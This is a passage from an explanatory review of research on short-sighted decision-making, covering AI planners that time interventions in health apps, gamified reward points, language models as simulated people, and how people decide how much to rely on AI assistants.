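*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) considers people who don't yet know what they like, such as someone trying out film genres before discovering that she prefers thrillers. What an observer can infer about her preferences depends on how she learns. If the observer knows only that her average loss from choosing badly shrinks to zero over time, it can guess that her best option is whatever she chose last, and this guess becomes good as she improves. But it can't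 work out how much better that option is than the others, because she may end up watching thrillers almost all the time whether she likes comedies nearly as much or can't stand them.

If she keeps making Boltzmann-type errors after she has learned, the observer can recover more. Someone who picks thrillers four times as often as comedies likes them more by ln 4, or about 1.4, in units set by how random her choices are. With enough data, the observer can use these frequencies to work out how much more she likes any one option than another. Her errors are useful for much the same reason that the short-sighted drivers' were.

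Abdel Sadek and colleagues set the discount factor to 1 throughout, so their learners value future rewards as much as immediate ones. A real patient may be present-biased and also unsure how much the exercises will hurt or help. If she skips the first two weeks and then exercises regularly, none of these methods shows whether she has learned that the exercises work or whether recovery is now close enough to matter to her.

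### Language models as stand-ins for people

Experiments on people are slow and expensive, so some researchers have tried simulating human behaviour with language models instead. Coletta, Dwarakanath and colleagues (2024) report encouraging results with OpenAI's GPT-4 in *LLM-driven Imitation of Subrational Behavior*. They asked GPT-4 to continue a story about a child who could have one sweet now or two later, and trained a simpler program to imitate the answers. The simulated two-year-old took the sweet at once and the five-year-old waited, broadly in line with the marshmallow experiments.

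They also adapted O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the films and the report. GPT-4 played students with different grades, and those with low grades wrote the report later.

These results show that GPT-4 could reproduce well-known patterns, but a modeller needs more than that. Each condition had only ten answers, and nobody estimated a β or a *k* from them. The prompt for the student said that grades measure commitment to academic work, which comes close to telling the model how to answer. The simulated children were more inclined to wait when the delay was the original 15 minutes, so the researchers used two hours. Coletta and colleagues warn about such sensitivity to wording, but say that memorised training data is not a problem, since it makes the behaviour more human-like. It is a problem for someone who wants to predict the behaviour of a new group of patients, because a model can repeat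 the results of old experiments without being able to predict new ones.

Later comparisons with people are less favourable. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) gave language models a standard questionnaire of 27 choices between money now and more money later. The models' discount rate *k* was below 0.005, 3 to 8 times lower than the human rate of about 0.013. Making the models reason step by step did not reliably bring them closer to people. It increased present bias in a 4-billion-parameter model and made an 8-billion-parameter model unusually patient. The models' time preferences also shifted between contexts, and Rios-Sialer and colleagues argue for controlling these preferences explicitly instead of relying on training.

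Other studies suggest that a language model may not have one stable discount rate. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) offered models many combinations of amounts and delays, and reports that most did not choose the later payment more consistently as its terms improved. In Mazyaki, Naghizadeh and colleagues' *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), two reasoning models switched to later payments when the prompt told them to be future-oriented, but only partly adjusted their choices to the identity or country of the person they were deciding for. A researcher could probably get almost any average *k* by rewording the prompt, but would have trouble getting realistic differences between people.

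The models in the questionnaire study were small, and larger ones may imitate people better. Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested models on a choice between $20,000 in six months and a larger sum in ten years, with a deadline that only the first could meet. The 4-billion-parameter model chose the larger sum about half the time, even though it would arrive too late, while leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI chose correctly in at least 95 per cent of cases. But a model that plans well may still be poor at imitating someone who plans badly. A fair test would be to have a model predict the results of a new effort experiment before they are published.

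Researchers can also use the methods in this section to study language models themselves. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) fits a model's apparent preferences together with discounting, limited planning, random error and a tendency to repeat the last action. It notes that a formula fitted this way can describe a model's choices even if the model doesn't calculate anything like it. Similarly, a γ or β fitted to a person's choices can describe them even if the person doesn't calculate with it.

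For the shoulder app, taking *k* from a language model would lead to overconfidence. With a *k* of 0.005 a day, recovery in six weeks keeps 83 per cent of its value, compared with 65 per cent at the human figure of 0.013. The simulated patients would therefore exercise more readily than the questionnaire suggests real people would. The questionnaire also measures only patience about money.

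## Planning help for a short-sighted person

An app that has estimated a patient's γ and effort cost *c* still has to choose when to intervene and which of the two to change. Nofshin and colleagues built an AI planner for this, with its own Markov decision process in which the patient is part of the environment. At each step, the AI observes her progress and her last action, then raises her γ, lowers her *c* or does nothing. Both interventions carry a penalty and wear off after one step, and she still makes the decision herself. To raise γ, the app might guide her through imagining that her shoulder has already recovered. To lower *c*, it might offer a badge, an encouraging message or cash.

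### The value of carrying on

The patient's levels of progress form a chain with recovery at one end. Suppose recovery is worth *G*, and each session moves her up one level with probability *p* and otherwise leaves her where she is. One level from recovery, the value of exercising until it works is

*V* = −*c* + γ(*pG* + (1 − *p*)*V*),

because she feels the effort now, and next time she has either recovered or faces the same choice again. Solving for *V* gives (γ*pG* − *c*)/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)). Repeating this for each level further back gives the value of pursuing the goal from *n* levels away:

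*V*(*n*) = *q*ⁿ*G* − *c*(1 − *q*ⁿ)/(1 − γ), where *q* = γ*p*/(1 − γ(1 − *p*)).

*q* works like a discount factor per level. If every session succeeds, *q* equals γ, which gives the formula used for the shoulder patient at the start. If some sessions fail, *q* is lower than γ because each level takes longer.

She compares *V*(*n*) with the value of skipping exercise until she quits. In the full model, quitting brings some relief, and slipping back a level is unpleasant. Without those payoffs, she exercises whenever *V*(*n*) is positive. The table shows how many steps from recovery each of four people would start exercising if *G* is 10 and progress is certain. The last two columns use the amounts of help in Nofshin and colleagues' simulations.

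| γ | *c* | Without help | With γ raised by 0.3 | With *c* lowered by 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 13 | 33 | any distance |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3 | any distance |
| 0.1 | 2 | never | 1 | never |

In the first row, γ rises only to 1, its maximum. If each session had a 50% chance of success, this person would start from 7 steps away instead of 13.

Lowering *c* from 0.3 to −0.1 makes the session mildly pleasant, so distance no longer matters. Shin and colleagues found this difference between the two kinds of help in their earlier model. Nothing limits how pleasant a session can become or how much someone can hate quitting, but γ and a person's confidence in making progress cannot exceed 1. When the patient is far from her goal, their app therefore tries to lower the effort cost or make quitting less appealing, for example with a "streak" of days that she would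 lose by stopping. It tries to raise γ or her confidence when she is closer.

The best remedy sometimes targets something other than the person's fault. For someone overconfident about her progress, the app raises her discount factor, γ, when she gets close to her goal, and for someone farsighted it raises confidence.

The model assumes that the patient plans as if all this help will last for the whole programme, although it wears off after one step. This may overstate the help's effect, because someone who knew that next week's sessions would be as unpleasant as ever might respond less.

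### Three windows

The patient from the opening example has a γ of 0.6 and an effort cost of 1, and exercises only in the last three weeks. If the app raises her γ to 0.9, she will exercise from six weeks away. Lowering her effort cost to 0.6 instead doesn't extend the three weeks, because at four weeks the value of carrying on is still just below zero. The best plan is therefore to do nothing at seven weeks or more, raise γ between six weeks and four, and do nothing in the last three weeks.

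Nofshin and colleagues prove that the best plan for any chain has this form, although some of the three windows may be empty. In the first window the AI can't help, or can't do so at an acceptable cost. In the second it helps, and in the third she needs no help. The proof relies on help being costly, which makes it wasteful where it can't change what she does or where she would exercise anyway. In between, the AI has to help at every step or not at all, because she stops exercising as soon as it stops helping.

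The penalty for each intervention determines how early the AI starts helping. In the simulations, the AI loses 50 points if the person quits, gains 1 if she reaches the goal and loses 1 for each intervention. A patient six weeks from recovery needs three interventions, so the AI loses far fewer points by helping her than by letting her quit. If the penalty were 20 points, three interventions would lose it more than letting her quit, and it would start helping only when she was five weeks from recovery.

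### The patient who will start tomorrow

For a person with an effort cost of 0.3 per step, a β of 0.75 and a δ of 1, present bias only slightly reduces the distance from which she would find the goal worth pursuing. Without present bias, the limit is 33 steps, since 10 − 0.3 × 33 is just above zero. With it, the limit is 32 steps.

The person with a γ of 0.1 doesn't want to start until she is one step from the goal, but the present-biased person wants to reach it from almost anywhere. If the present-biased person is naive, though, she postpones each step unless waiting a day would reduce her payoff by more than *c*(1 − β)/β, which is 0.1 here. Waiting doesn't reduce her payoff in this simple chain, so she puts off even the last step.

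The low-γ person needs help near the goal, where a temporary rise in γ extends her reach from one step to three. Raising the discount factor does nothing for the present-biased person, whose δ is already 1. She needs a deadline. Suppose she is 32 steps away, can take one step a day and loses the reward if she isn't finished in 32 days. Skipping today would now cost her the whole goal, so she starts, and she has the same reason to continue every day after that. An AI that can only change γ and *c* would have to make the session more pleasant every day and pay each time. (Real deadlines are less dependable, as Bisin and Hyndman found with their students.)

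Nofshin and colleagues' full model does give people a reason not to delay, because each skipped session carries a risk of quitting. In the simulations this risk is between 10 and 50 per cent, and the person knows it. With a risk of 10 per cent, the naive person would start from any distance under 30 steps, since she would then lose more than 0.1 by waiting a day. With a risk of 1 per cent, she would again put off even the last step. A patient who sincerely plans to exercise tomorrow probably doesn't think that skipping tonight gives her a one in ten chance of giving up altogether. So to reproduce procrastination, the modeller would have to add β and also let people underestimate the risk of quitting.

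### Different people, same plan

A planner can use a wrong model of the patient if it leads to the same help as the correct one. Nofshin and colleagues call two models of a person equivalent when the AI's best plan is the same for both, even if the models predict different behaviour. They prove that any model for which the AI's best plan has the three windows is equivalent to some chain.

This covers several more realistic patients. One becomes less likely to quit as she gets closer to recovery. Another measures progress by both the strength of her joint and the daily tasks she can manage. The planner can reduce these to one scale if every shortest route from giving up to recovery has the same length. A third may stop suddenly for any of several reasons, such as a new injury. The right plan for a patient on whom the interventions backfire is the same as for one on whom they have no effect.

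The result covers only plans that use the kinds of help available to the AI. If the AI can't set deadlines, its best available plan for a procrastinator may miss the easiest remedy. Someone also has to identify the right chain from the patient's behaviour, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that they can.

In *Discovering User Types*, Ankile, Ham and colleagues (2023) describe a way to tell in advance which trait to work on. They plot γ against confidence and colour each point by what a person with those traits would do. In one of their artificial worlds, a person can walk to a small reward nearby or a larger one further away. Her choice depends largely on her γ and hardly at all on her confidence. An observer of this choice can tell low γ from high but learns little about confidence, so an app with a new user should start with γ.

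The map for the chain is less tidy. Suppose a patient is five steps from recovery, with an effort cost of 0.3 and a goal worth 10. With a γ of 0.9, she exercises if she thinks each session has at least a one in three chance of moving her up. With a γ of 0.6, she needs to be about 95 per cent sure. With a γ of 0.5, she skips even if she is certain, so encouragement about her progress won't change her decision. If she thinks the chance is only 10 per cent, she skips whatever her γ.

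Ankile and colleagues also treat two tasks as equivalent if their maps have the same shape, which they check by counting how often behaviour changes along the edges. Dieting and physiotherapy might then call for the same kind of help, although the actions are different. Their rule is to choose the trait along which behaviour varies most on the map. This works best if people are spread evenly over the map, because a boundary at a γ of 0.3 matters little if nearly everyone has a γ above 0.8.

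### Tests on simulated patients

Nofshin and colleagues tested their planner on 200 simulated people per experiment. The planner did not know each person's traits at the start. It estimated them by generating many random sets of values and keeping the set that best fit the person's past actions. When the simulated people followed the chain model, the planner learned to do as well as an "oracle" that knew their traits from the start, and it learned faster than the alternatives. A standard method that learns by trial and error without a model of the person needed at least 100 episodes to beat random help.

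An episode runs until the person reaches the goal or quits, so even an AI that learns quickly would need a shoulder patient to persist for an unusually long time. The main comparison uses the sixth episode, by which time the same patient would have already recovered or given up five times.

The researchers then broke the model's assumptions one at a time. The table shows the AI's average score in the sixth episode for some of these tests, alongside that of the best of five alternatives, which included always giving the same kind of help. Scores closer to zero are better.

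| What the chain model gets wrong | Small error: planner | Small error: best alternative | Large error: planner | Large error: best alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the goal varies | −5.5 | −14.8 | −6.9 | −14.7 |
| γ varies | −7.8 | −15.8 | −20.7 | −21.2 |
| Effort cost varies | −14.5 | −14.4 | −36.0 | −33.4 |
| Chance of progress varies | −5.8 | −15.2 | −19.4 | −17.9 |
| Person makes random errors | −7.2 | −16.0 | −24.3 | −23.4 |
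| Distance to the goal is wrong | −21.2 | −15.6 | −35.8 | −24.5 |

Small fluctuations in γ did little harm, and the planner kept a clear lead. Fluctuations in effort cost worsened every method's results, including the oracle's. Nofshin and colleagues conclude that an app should track things that predict effort cost, such as mood. The planner also did badly when it misjudged how far people were from their goal. This was the only test in which it did clearly worse than an alternative.

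The comparison between γ and effort cost is limited because the researchers varied all rewards by the same absolute amount, up to 0.5 either way for a small error and 2.5 for a large one. The average effort cost was between 0.2 and 1, so even a small error could triple it or make effort rewarding. The goal was worth between 5 and 15, so the same error hardly changed it. The table therefore shows that large errors in effort cost are harmful, but not that effort cost matters more than γ when both are off by the same proportion.

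The traits in these tests also fluctuate from one step to the next. None of the simulated people had present bias, and none grew tired of the app's messages, although Nofshin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated interventions tend to lose their effect. They tested only one error at a time and left out people who could not reach the goal even with the oracle's help. Leaving these people out makes all the scores look better but does not change which method does best.

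The researchers simulated all the people and chose the ranges for their traits. They drew γ evenly from 0.01 to 0.99, so about half of the simulated people give the next step less than half the weight of the present one. Most estimates of β from effort experiments are above 0.8. The benefit of working on γ also depends on the assumption, untested here, that an intervention can raise someone's γ by 0.3.

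### Dieters who look one day ahead

*Behavioral Analytics for Myopic Agents* (Mintz, Aswani and colleagues, 2017) takes the same idea closer to practice, with a more extreme form of short-sightedness. It models a dieter who looks only one day ahead. Each day she chooses how much to eat and how far to walk, balancing tomorrow's weight against her usual habits. She also dislikes falling short of the step goal on her phone. This dislike fades over time, but grows again when she meets a goal or sees a counsellor.

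The planner can change step goals freely but has a limited number of clinic visits to share out. It estimates each dieter's traits from recorded weight and steps, predicts how she would respond to different schedules, and gives the visits to the people they should help most. It repeats this as new data come in.

To choose a schedule, the planner has to solve a problem that contains each dieter's own decision problem. Such nested problems are usually very hard, but the one-day horizon makes this one feasible, because the choices of a dieter who looks only a day ahead can be written as a few conditions inside the planner's problem. Mintz and colleagues could then solve it with standard software, which took about 17 seconds per person on average. They prove that, if the model is right, the schedules approach the best possible ones as data accumulate.

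The planner was tested on 30 simulated people whose traits came from the treatment group of a five-month weight-loss trial. In that trial, each person had seven clinic visits, and 18 of the 30 lost at least 5 per cent of their weight. In the simulation, the planner matched this result with 40 to 60 per cent of the visits, hence the headline claim that it cuts costs by up to 60 per cent. A simpler rule, which gave more visits to people close to the target, needed 80 to 95 per cent of the visits.

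The simulated dieters followed the planner's own model, so these are the savings it can achieve when everyone behaves exactly as that model predicts. The savings also depend on how success is defined. When only a 5 per cent weight loss counts, the planner concentrates on people who are close to that target, and at some budgets those who miss it lose less weight than they did under the original programme.

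Some of the same researchers then built a phone app, CalFit, that uses this method to set step goals. *Evaluating Machine Learning–Based Automated Personalized Daily Step Goals* (Zhou, Fukuoka and colleagues, 2018) reports a ten-week test of the app on 64 university employees. Everyone had the same goals for the first week. After that, 34 people received personal goals that the app recalculated every week, and the other 30 had a fixed goal of 10,000 steps a day.

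Daily steps fell in both groups, by 390 with personal goals and by 1,350 with the fixed goal. The difference was 960 steps (95 per cent confidence interval 90 to 1,830). Zhou and colleagues suspect that steps fell because people walked more than usual in the first week, when the app was new. By the last week, people with personal goals met them on 34 per cent of days, compared with 19 per cent for people with the fixed goal.

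The result is encouraging but fragile, because much of it comes from the final week. In the weekly averages, people with personal goals walked 467 more steps a day in week 8, 274 more in week 9 and 1,078 more in week 10. A longer trial would show whether the gap lasted.

The trial also provides little evidence about short-sightedness. A goal of 10,000 steps is discouraging for someone who walks 7,000, and almost any sensible personal goal might do better. Zhou and colleagues cite a study in which a simple rule that based each new goal on the past ten days' steps led to 1,130 more daily steps than a fixed goal of 10,000. A fairer test of the model would compare CalFit with that rule. The trial involved no counselling, so it did not test the saving in clinic visits.

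Few other apps of this kind have been properly tested. *Smartphone-Based Interventions to Reduce Sedentary Behavior and Promote Physical Activity*, a review of apps built on models that update as people's behaviour changes, found only six studies that reported whether the intervention worked.

### Making the best action pay at once

The planners described so far have to estimate how short-sighted each person is. Another approach changes people's immediate rewards so that their short-sightedness no longer matters. In *Gamification of Behavior Change*, Lieder, Chen and colleagues (2024) use a method that Falk Lieder had developed earlier with other researchers. An app adds points to each action so that whatever is best in the long run is also best right now.

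The method starts by computing the long-run value *V*(*s*) of every state *s*, using a discount factor γ that reflects the person's considered interests, not her impatience. An action that takes her from state *s* to state *s′* then earns

γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*)

points. Adding the action's ordinary reward *r* gives *r* + γ*V*(*s′*) − *V*(*s*). The last term is the same for every action available in *s*, and the rest is what the Bellman update maximises. The best long-run action therefore has the highest immediate total. That total is zero on average, and every worse action has a negative one.

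Suppose the patient is ten steps from a recovery worth 10, each session has an effort cost of 0.3, and the long-run γ is 0.99. Her present state is worth 6.175, and the next one up is worth 6.541. Exercising earns her 0.99 × 6.541 − 6.175 = 0.3 points, which exactly offsets the effort cost. Skipping leaves her where she is and loses her about 0.06 points. Since skipping makes her worse off today, even someone who ignores everything after today will exercise, as will someone with a γ of 0.6 or a naive person with present bias.

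A designer who chose the points by intuition might reward the wrong thing. If an app gives points for every level gained and takes none away for falling back, a user can collect points by going up and down. Under the formula, she loses on the way down the points she gained on the way up, apart from discounting. Programmers use such bonuses in machine learning to speed up a computer's learning. Andrew Ng and others in that field proved that points of this form leave the best plan unchanged for any function *V*, correct or not, as long as the person discounts by the γ in the formula. For someone more short-sighted than that, the values of *V* also have to be right.

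The method is therefore insensitive to γ but sensitive to effort cost. If the patient's *c* is really 0.4, exercising leaves her 0.1 worse off today, while skipping leaves her only 0.06 worse off, so if she considers only today, she skips again. Awarding ten times as many points would leave more room for error, but it could also push her into steps that aren't worth the effort. The calculation also assumes that a point is worth as much to her as a unit of effort, and an app has no obvious way to check this.

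Computing *V* for a whole to-do list is also difficult because each extra task doubles the number of states. *Optimal to-do list gamification* (2020) reduces the work by computing values first for a person's goals and then for the tasks within each goal.

### Experiments with points

Four earlier online experiments tested computed points on people. In the first, 186 people played a game in which they flew a plane between six cities, and the best route included a large loss. Without help, the median player lost 18.75 points per round. With computed points built into the rewards, the median player gained 5. A hand-designed bonus for flying towards the most profitable city made no significant difference.

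In the second experiment, players did significantly better when the game added the points to the ordinary rewards and showed a single total. When players saw the points separately and had to do the addition themselves, they did no better than players without any points, perhaps because people who avoid planning ahead also avoid arithmetic.

The third experiment tested something closer to procrastination. People had a list of five writing assignments and could earn $20 by finishing them all before a deadline. Among those who saw computed points, or the same amounts shown as virtual dollars, 85 per cent finished, compared with 56 per cent of those who saw no points or an equal number for every task. Most of the benefit came from getting people to start. Nearly everyone who completed the first assignment completed the rest, with or without computed points.

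The fourth experiment added a second project that took as much work but paid only $1. With computed points, 11 per cent of people spent time on it, compared with 42 per cent when points depended only on a task's length and 33 per cent without points. But the share who finished the valuable project was not significantly higher with computed points (42 per cent) than without them (35 per cent).

These results are good evidence that the size of the reward matters, because the designers chose some people's points in simpler ways. They are weaker evidence about everyday life, where nobody tells the app that one project is worth $20 and another $1.

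Lieder and colleagues applied the method in a chatbot that helps people form a habit of drinking water at a set time. They represent the habit's strength as a number between 0 and 1. Each success raises it by a tenth of the remaining gap to 1, and each miss lowers it by a tenth of its current value. Drinking the water takes less effort as the habit grows, so each success earns fewer points. Someone who drank the water on two of the last seven days starts at 2/7, earns 9 points for the next success and loses 4 for a miss.

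The study recruited 132 people. Over 21 days, those who received points reported drinking the water on 14.7 days on average. People who received reminders and encouraging messages without points reported 11.6 days, as did people who received no points or messages. Once the points stopped, the groups no longer differed, and the points had not made the habit any stronger.

The trial may have been too short for a habit to form. In the model, someone starting with no habit needs 22 successes in a row to reach the target strength of 0.9, but the trial had only 21 days with points. The trial also had no group with ordinary points, such as 5 for every success, so the results show that points helped but not that computed points work better than ordinary ones. The chatbot also relied on people's own reports, and the group with reminders and no points used it less often, which may account for part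 of the difference in results.

If points work only while they last, they suit a task that ends, such as a course of physiotherapy, better than a lifelong habit. They might also help by making the task less dull. *Gamification Box* (2026) reports that personalised rewards made uninteresting tasks more enjoyable, although people did not perform better over the short test. In the shoulder model, such rewards lower *c*, and for a patient many weeks from recovery, lowering *c* can matter more than raising γ.

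## Deciding how much to rely on an AI

The apps described so far try to get a person to do her own work. An AI assistant can do the work for her, so she has to decide each time whether to accept its answer or solve the problem herself. If practice keeps her skills up, this choice also affects how well she can do the work later.

### When a less accurate answer is good enough

Holstein and colleagues start with a single question. The person earns *R* if the final answer is right and loses *L* if it is wrong. The AI is right with probability *A*. She is right with probability *H* if she makes the effort, which costs her *c*. Accepting the AI's answer is worth

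*AR* − (1 − *A*)*L*,

and working alone is worth

*HR* − (1 − *H*)*L* − *c*.

Accepting is at least as good when

*A* ≥ *H* − *c*/(*R* + *L*).

If *R* and *L* are both 1 and *c* is 0.2, the last term is 0.1. Someone who would be right 85 per cent of the time on her own therefore accepts the answer of an AI that is right 75 per cent of the time, because the ten extra points of accuracy are worth only 0.2 to her, the same as the effort cost. Holstein and colleagues call this overreliance. It is a problem mainly for an employer or a client, who wants the right answer and doesn't have to make the effort.

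Higher stakes should reduce the gap. If *R* and *L* are 5 and *c* stays at 0.2, she gives up only two points of accuracy. But if *c* rises in proportion to the stakes, as it may for mental work, the gap stays at ten points.

Discounting has not mattered so far because the effort and the payoff happen at the same time. Suppose she finds out next week whether the answer was right. Present bias then shrinks *R* and *L* but not the effort, and the last term becomes *c*/(β(*R* + *L*)). With a β of 0.83, she accepts an AI up to 12 points less accurate than she is. If she gave next week a weight of 0.1, like the "myopic" shoulder patient, the term would be 1 and she would accept any answer. A modeller who used that value would predict that nobody does the work when the results come later.

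### Paying people to think

Holstein and colleagues propose a bonus for people who work alone and get the answer right. For someone with an effort cost of *c* who is right with probability *H*, a bonus of *c*/*H* cancels the effort cost on average. If *c* is 0.2 and the person is right 80 per cent of the time, the bonus is 0.25.

One experiment tested bonuses on 180 people, who had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then either accepted that answer or went to another screen to choose one themselves. One group earned 6p for every correct answer. A second earned 3p, plus a flat bonus of 3p for each correct answer they chose themselves. A third earned 3p, plus a targeted bonus of 6p available only when the AI's confidence was low.

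| | No bonus | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer | 51% | 13% | 20% |
| Accuracy on all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The bonuses clearly changed how often people accepted the AI's answer, but their effect on accuracy is much less certain. Holstein and colleagues report the accuracy differences as statistically significant. However, the overall differences are only about a tenth of a standard deviation, which could easily be chance with 60 people in each group. Even the seven-point gain on images where people usually beat the AI is only a quarter of a standard deviation. The targeted group also worked more slowly. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 correct answers for that group and 16.3 for the group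 without a bonus.

Many people exploited the scheme by choosing to work alone, then entering the AI's answer and collecting the bonus. In the flat-bonus group, 45 per cent of answers fitted this pattern, compared with 17 per cent without a bonus. Some of these people may simply have agreed with the AI, but several admitted in their comments that they wanted the money.

The bonuses were also far larger than the formula gives, unless the effort was very unpleasant. Someone in the flat-bonus group who was right 60 per cent of the time could expect 3.6p from answering alone and at most 3p from accepting an AI's answer, even if the AI was always right. She should therefore ignore the AI unless she would give up more than 0.6p to avoid the effort of answering. The experiment shows that pay affects whether people rely on an AI, but because the researchers did not measure *c*, it does not show how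 much of that reliance comes from avoiding effort.

### How a better AI can lower output

Aouad and colleagues let the worker choose how much effort to make instead of only whether to make it. Output depends on the total of her effort, her skill and the AI's help, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. She stops when another unit of effort would add less to output than it costs her. If that point is a total of *x*\*, and skill and AI together supply *h*, her effort is

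*x*\* − *h*, or zero if *h* is already larger.

Her effort therefore makes up the difference between *x*\* and what her skill and the AI provide together. A better AI reduces that difference, so she puts in less effort and produces the same amount. Output starts to rise only when the AI and her skill together exceed *x*\*.

This changes in the full model, where skill depends on effort. Workers move up through skill levels faster when they make more effort, and move down at a constant rate. A better AI raises or maintains output at every level, but also leaves more workers at the lower levels.

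The table shows this calculation for one of the paper's numerical examples. There are two skill levels, worth 0 and 1, and a total input of *x* produces *x*/(1 + *x*). Effort costs 0.3 per unit. Beginners become skilled at a rate of 0.01 plus their effort, and skilled workers lose their skill at a rate of 1.

| AI's help | Beginner's effort | Share of time skilled | Long-run output | Output minus effort cost |
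|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.83 | 46% | 0.47 | 0.34 |
| 0.4 | 0.43 | 30% | 0.49 | 0.40 |
| 0.8 | 0.03 | 3% | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0 | 1% | 0.67 | 0.67 |

Improving the AI from 0.4 to 0.8 lowers long-run output to slightly less than workers would produce without any AI. Output is below the no-AI level only when the AI's help is between about 0.70 and 0.89. Above that range, the AI's help more than makes up for the lost skill. The last column rises throughout, because workers who produce less also work less. Aouad and colleagues show that this measure can also fall with other values.

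They prove that output can fall in this way under two conditions. Skill has to fade quickly enough, so the problem is more likely with a newly learned programming library than with basic arithmetic. The AI's help also has to slow learning by a larger proportion than it increases the advantage of being skilled. The example easily meets the second condition, because a beginner who makes no effort learns almost nothing. If she learned at a rate of about 0.84 without any effort, about half her rate when working without AI, output would no longer fall. Whether output falls therefore depends a lot on how much people learn while the AI does the work.

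### Would looking ahead help?

Aouad and colleagues also analyse a version with two skill levels in which workers look ahead instead of considering only the present step. A beginner who looks ahead works harder, because effort now brings the benefits of being skilled later. But a better AI makes skill less valuable to her, so her effort still falls as the AI improves. Aouad and colleagues prove that output can still fall if skill fades fast enough and the AI's help slows learning enough, although the exact threshold is different.

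In the example above, a beginner who gives all future steps equal weight makes an effort of about 1.5 without AI, while the short-sighted beginner makes an effort of 0.83. When the AI's help is 0.8, she still makes an effort of 0.77, while the short-sighted beginner makes almost none. As the AI improves, her long-run output rises from 0.54 without AI to about 0.63, drops to 0.58, and then rises again. In this case, a better AI can leave her less productive than a slightly worse one would, but never less productive than she would be without AI.

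She is also better off with each improvement. She could keep her effort the same and produce more, so if she chooses to produce less, she must value the saved effort more than the output she gives up. In this model, dislike of effort is enough to cause the loss of skill, and short-sightedness makes it worse.

Output can fall even when the worker's skill doesn't change, if the AI is unreliable and she must decide how much work to do before she knows whether it has succeeded. Suppose a finished report is worth 1, the effort of writing it herself is equivalent to a loss of 0.3, and the AI either produces the whole report or fails. If the AI succeeds 60 per cent of the time, writing the report herself raises expected output by 0.4, so she does it and the report is always ready. If the AI succeeds 80 per cent of the time, her work adds only 0.2, so she stops, and on average one report in five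 doesn't get written. Aouad and colleagues show that output would not fall if she could check the AI's work perfectly before deciding how much to do herself.

### When someone else chooses

A worker's employer often decides how much she uses AI. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, model a decision-maker who foresees the loss of skill and chooses what share of the work to give to the AI. The decision-maker maximises discounted output and faces no effort cost. The worker's skill drifts towards her full potential multiplied by the share of work she still does herself, so if she hands over half of her work, she ends up with half her potential skill.

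The next table uses values from one of their examples, for a tool that helps beginners and experts equally. Output without AI and the tool's own contribution are both set at 1. The discount rate is per unit of time, with the corresponding γ in brackets.

| Discount rate | Share of work given to AI | Output at first | Output in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (γ = 1) | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 (γ = 0.90) | 12.5% | 1.11 | 0.98 |
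| 0.3 (γ = 0.74) | 25% | 1.19 | 0.94 |

A more impatient decision-maker gets a larger gain at first and a larger loss later. One who doesn't discount the future has no long-run loss, because nobody would accept permanently lower output in return for a temporary gain. In the model by Aouad and colleagues, a perfectly patient worker can still choose lower output, because she gets an easier job in exchange. An economist who sees skills and output fall after a firm adopts AI therefore can't tell from this alone whether people are impatient or dislike effort.

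If the worker makes the choice in Caosun and Aral's model, she accepts the later loss knowingly. They call it an "augmentation trap" when the worker ends up worse off than if nobody had adopted AI. This can happen when the choice is made by a manager who looks less far ahead than she does. Suppose a manager with a γ of 0.74 gives a quarter of the work to the AI, and the worker's pay tracks her output. If her own γ is above 0.90, the early gains don't make up for the later losses. The trap can also occur when the manager is as patient as she is but ignores what her skill is worth to her elsewhere, such as in her next job.

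A firm may not notice the harm for years. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) extends the model to a firm with junior and senior staff and a manager who looks three years ahead. In the main simulation, the firm loses no output until 2032, when it runs short of senior staff, and the loss reaches 9 per cent by 2050. Those dates depend heavily on assumed rates of AI progress, one of which Catrinescu describes as the least well identified part of the model. But if the delay is close to that long, a manager with a three-year horizon has little reason to prevent the loss.

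### A temptation that nobody uses

The option of using AI can affect someone even if she turns it down. In *Taking the Easy Way Out* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2026), a junior researcher chooses between a quick project with an immediate payoff and a longer one with a larger payoff later. She can learn only by working without AI. Resisting an immediate payoff takes self-control, and the effort required rises with the square of the payoff she gives up.

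Suppose she succeeds 40 per cent of the time alone and 80 per cent with AI. Success is worth 1 on the quick project and 1.5, after discounting, on the long one. The self-control cost is 0.8 times the square of the expected payoff she passes up. Without AI, the long project is worth 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.47 to her and the quick one 0.4, so she chooses the long one.

When AI becomes available, the best immediate payoff rises to 0.8. If she still works alone, the long project is now worth 0.6 − 0.8 × 0.8² = 0.09 and the quick one is worth 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.4² = 0.27. With a discount factor of 0.9, she still refuses to use the AI because she values becoming skilled, but she switches to the quick project and is worse off for the time being.

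Ordinary present bias does not produce this effect, because β changes the weight of later payoffs, not the cost of resisting an option. The two accounts therefore differ on whether hiding the AI button would help someone who never presses it. Fudenberg and Levine show that AI can also encourage people to build skills. Skilled researchers face larger temptations, which may be a reason to stay unskilled, but AI exposes unskilled researchers to similar temptations, which weakens that reason. They also find that a researcher uses AI only if she is impatient enough, meaning that her discount factor is below some cutoff.

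### Small differences at the start

Many people don't plan their use of AI and use it more when it seems to work. Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model a learner who behaves this way. Her skill grows when she does tasks herself and fades when she delegates them. She delegates more when the AI does better than she does, and less when it does worse. The learner has no discount factor or effort cost, and reacts only to recent results.

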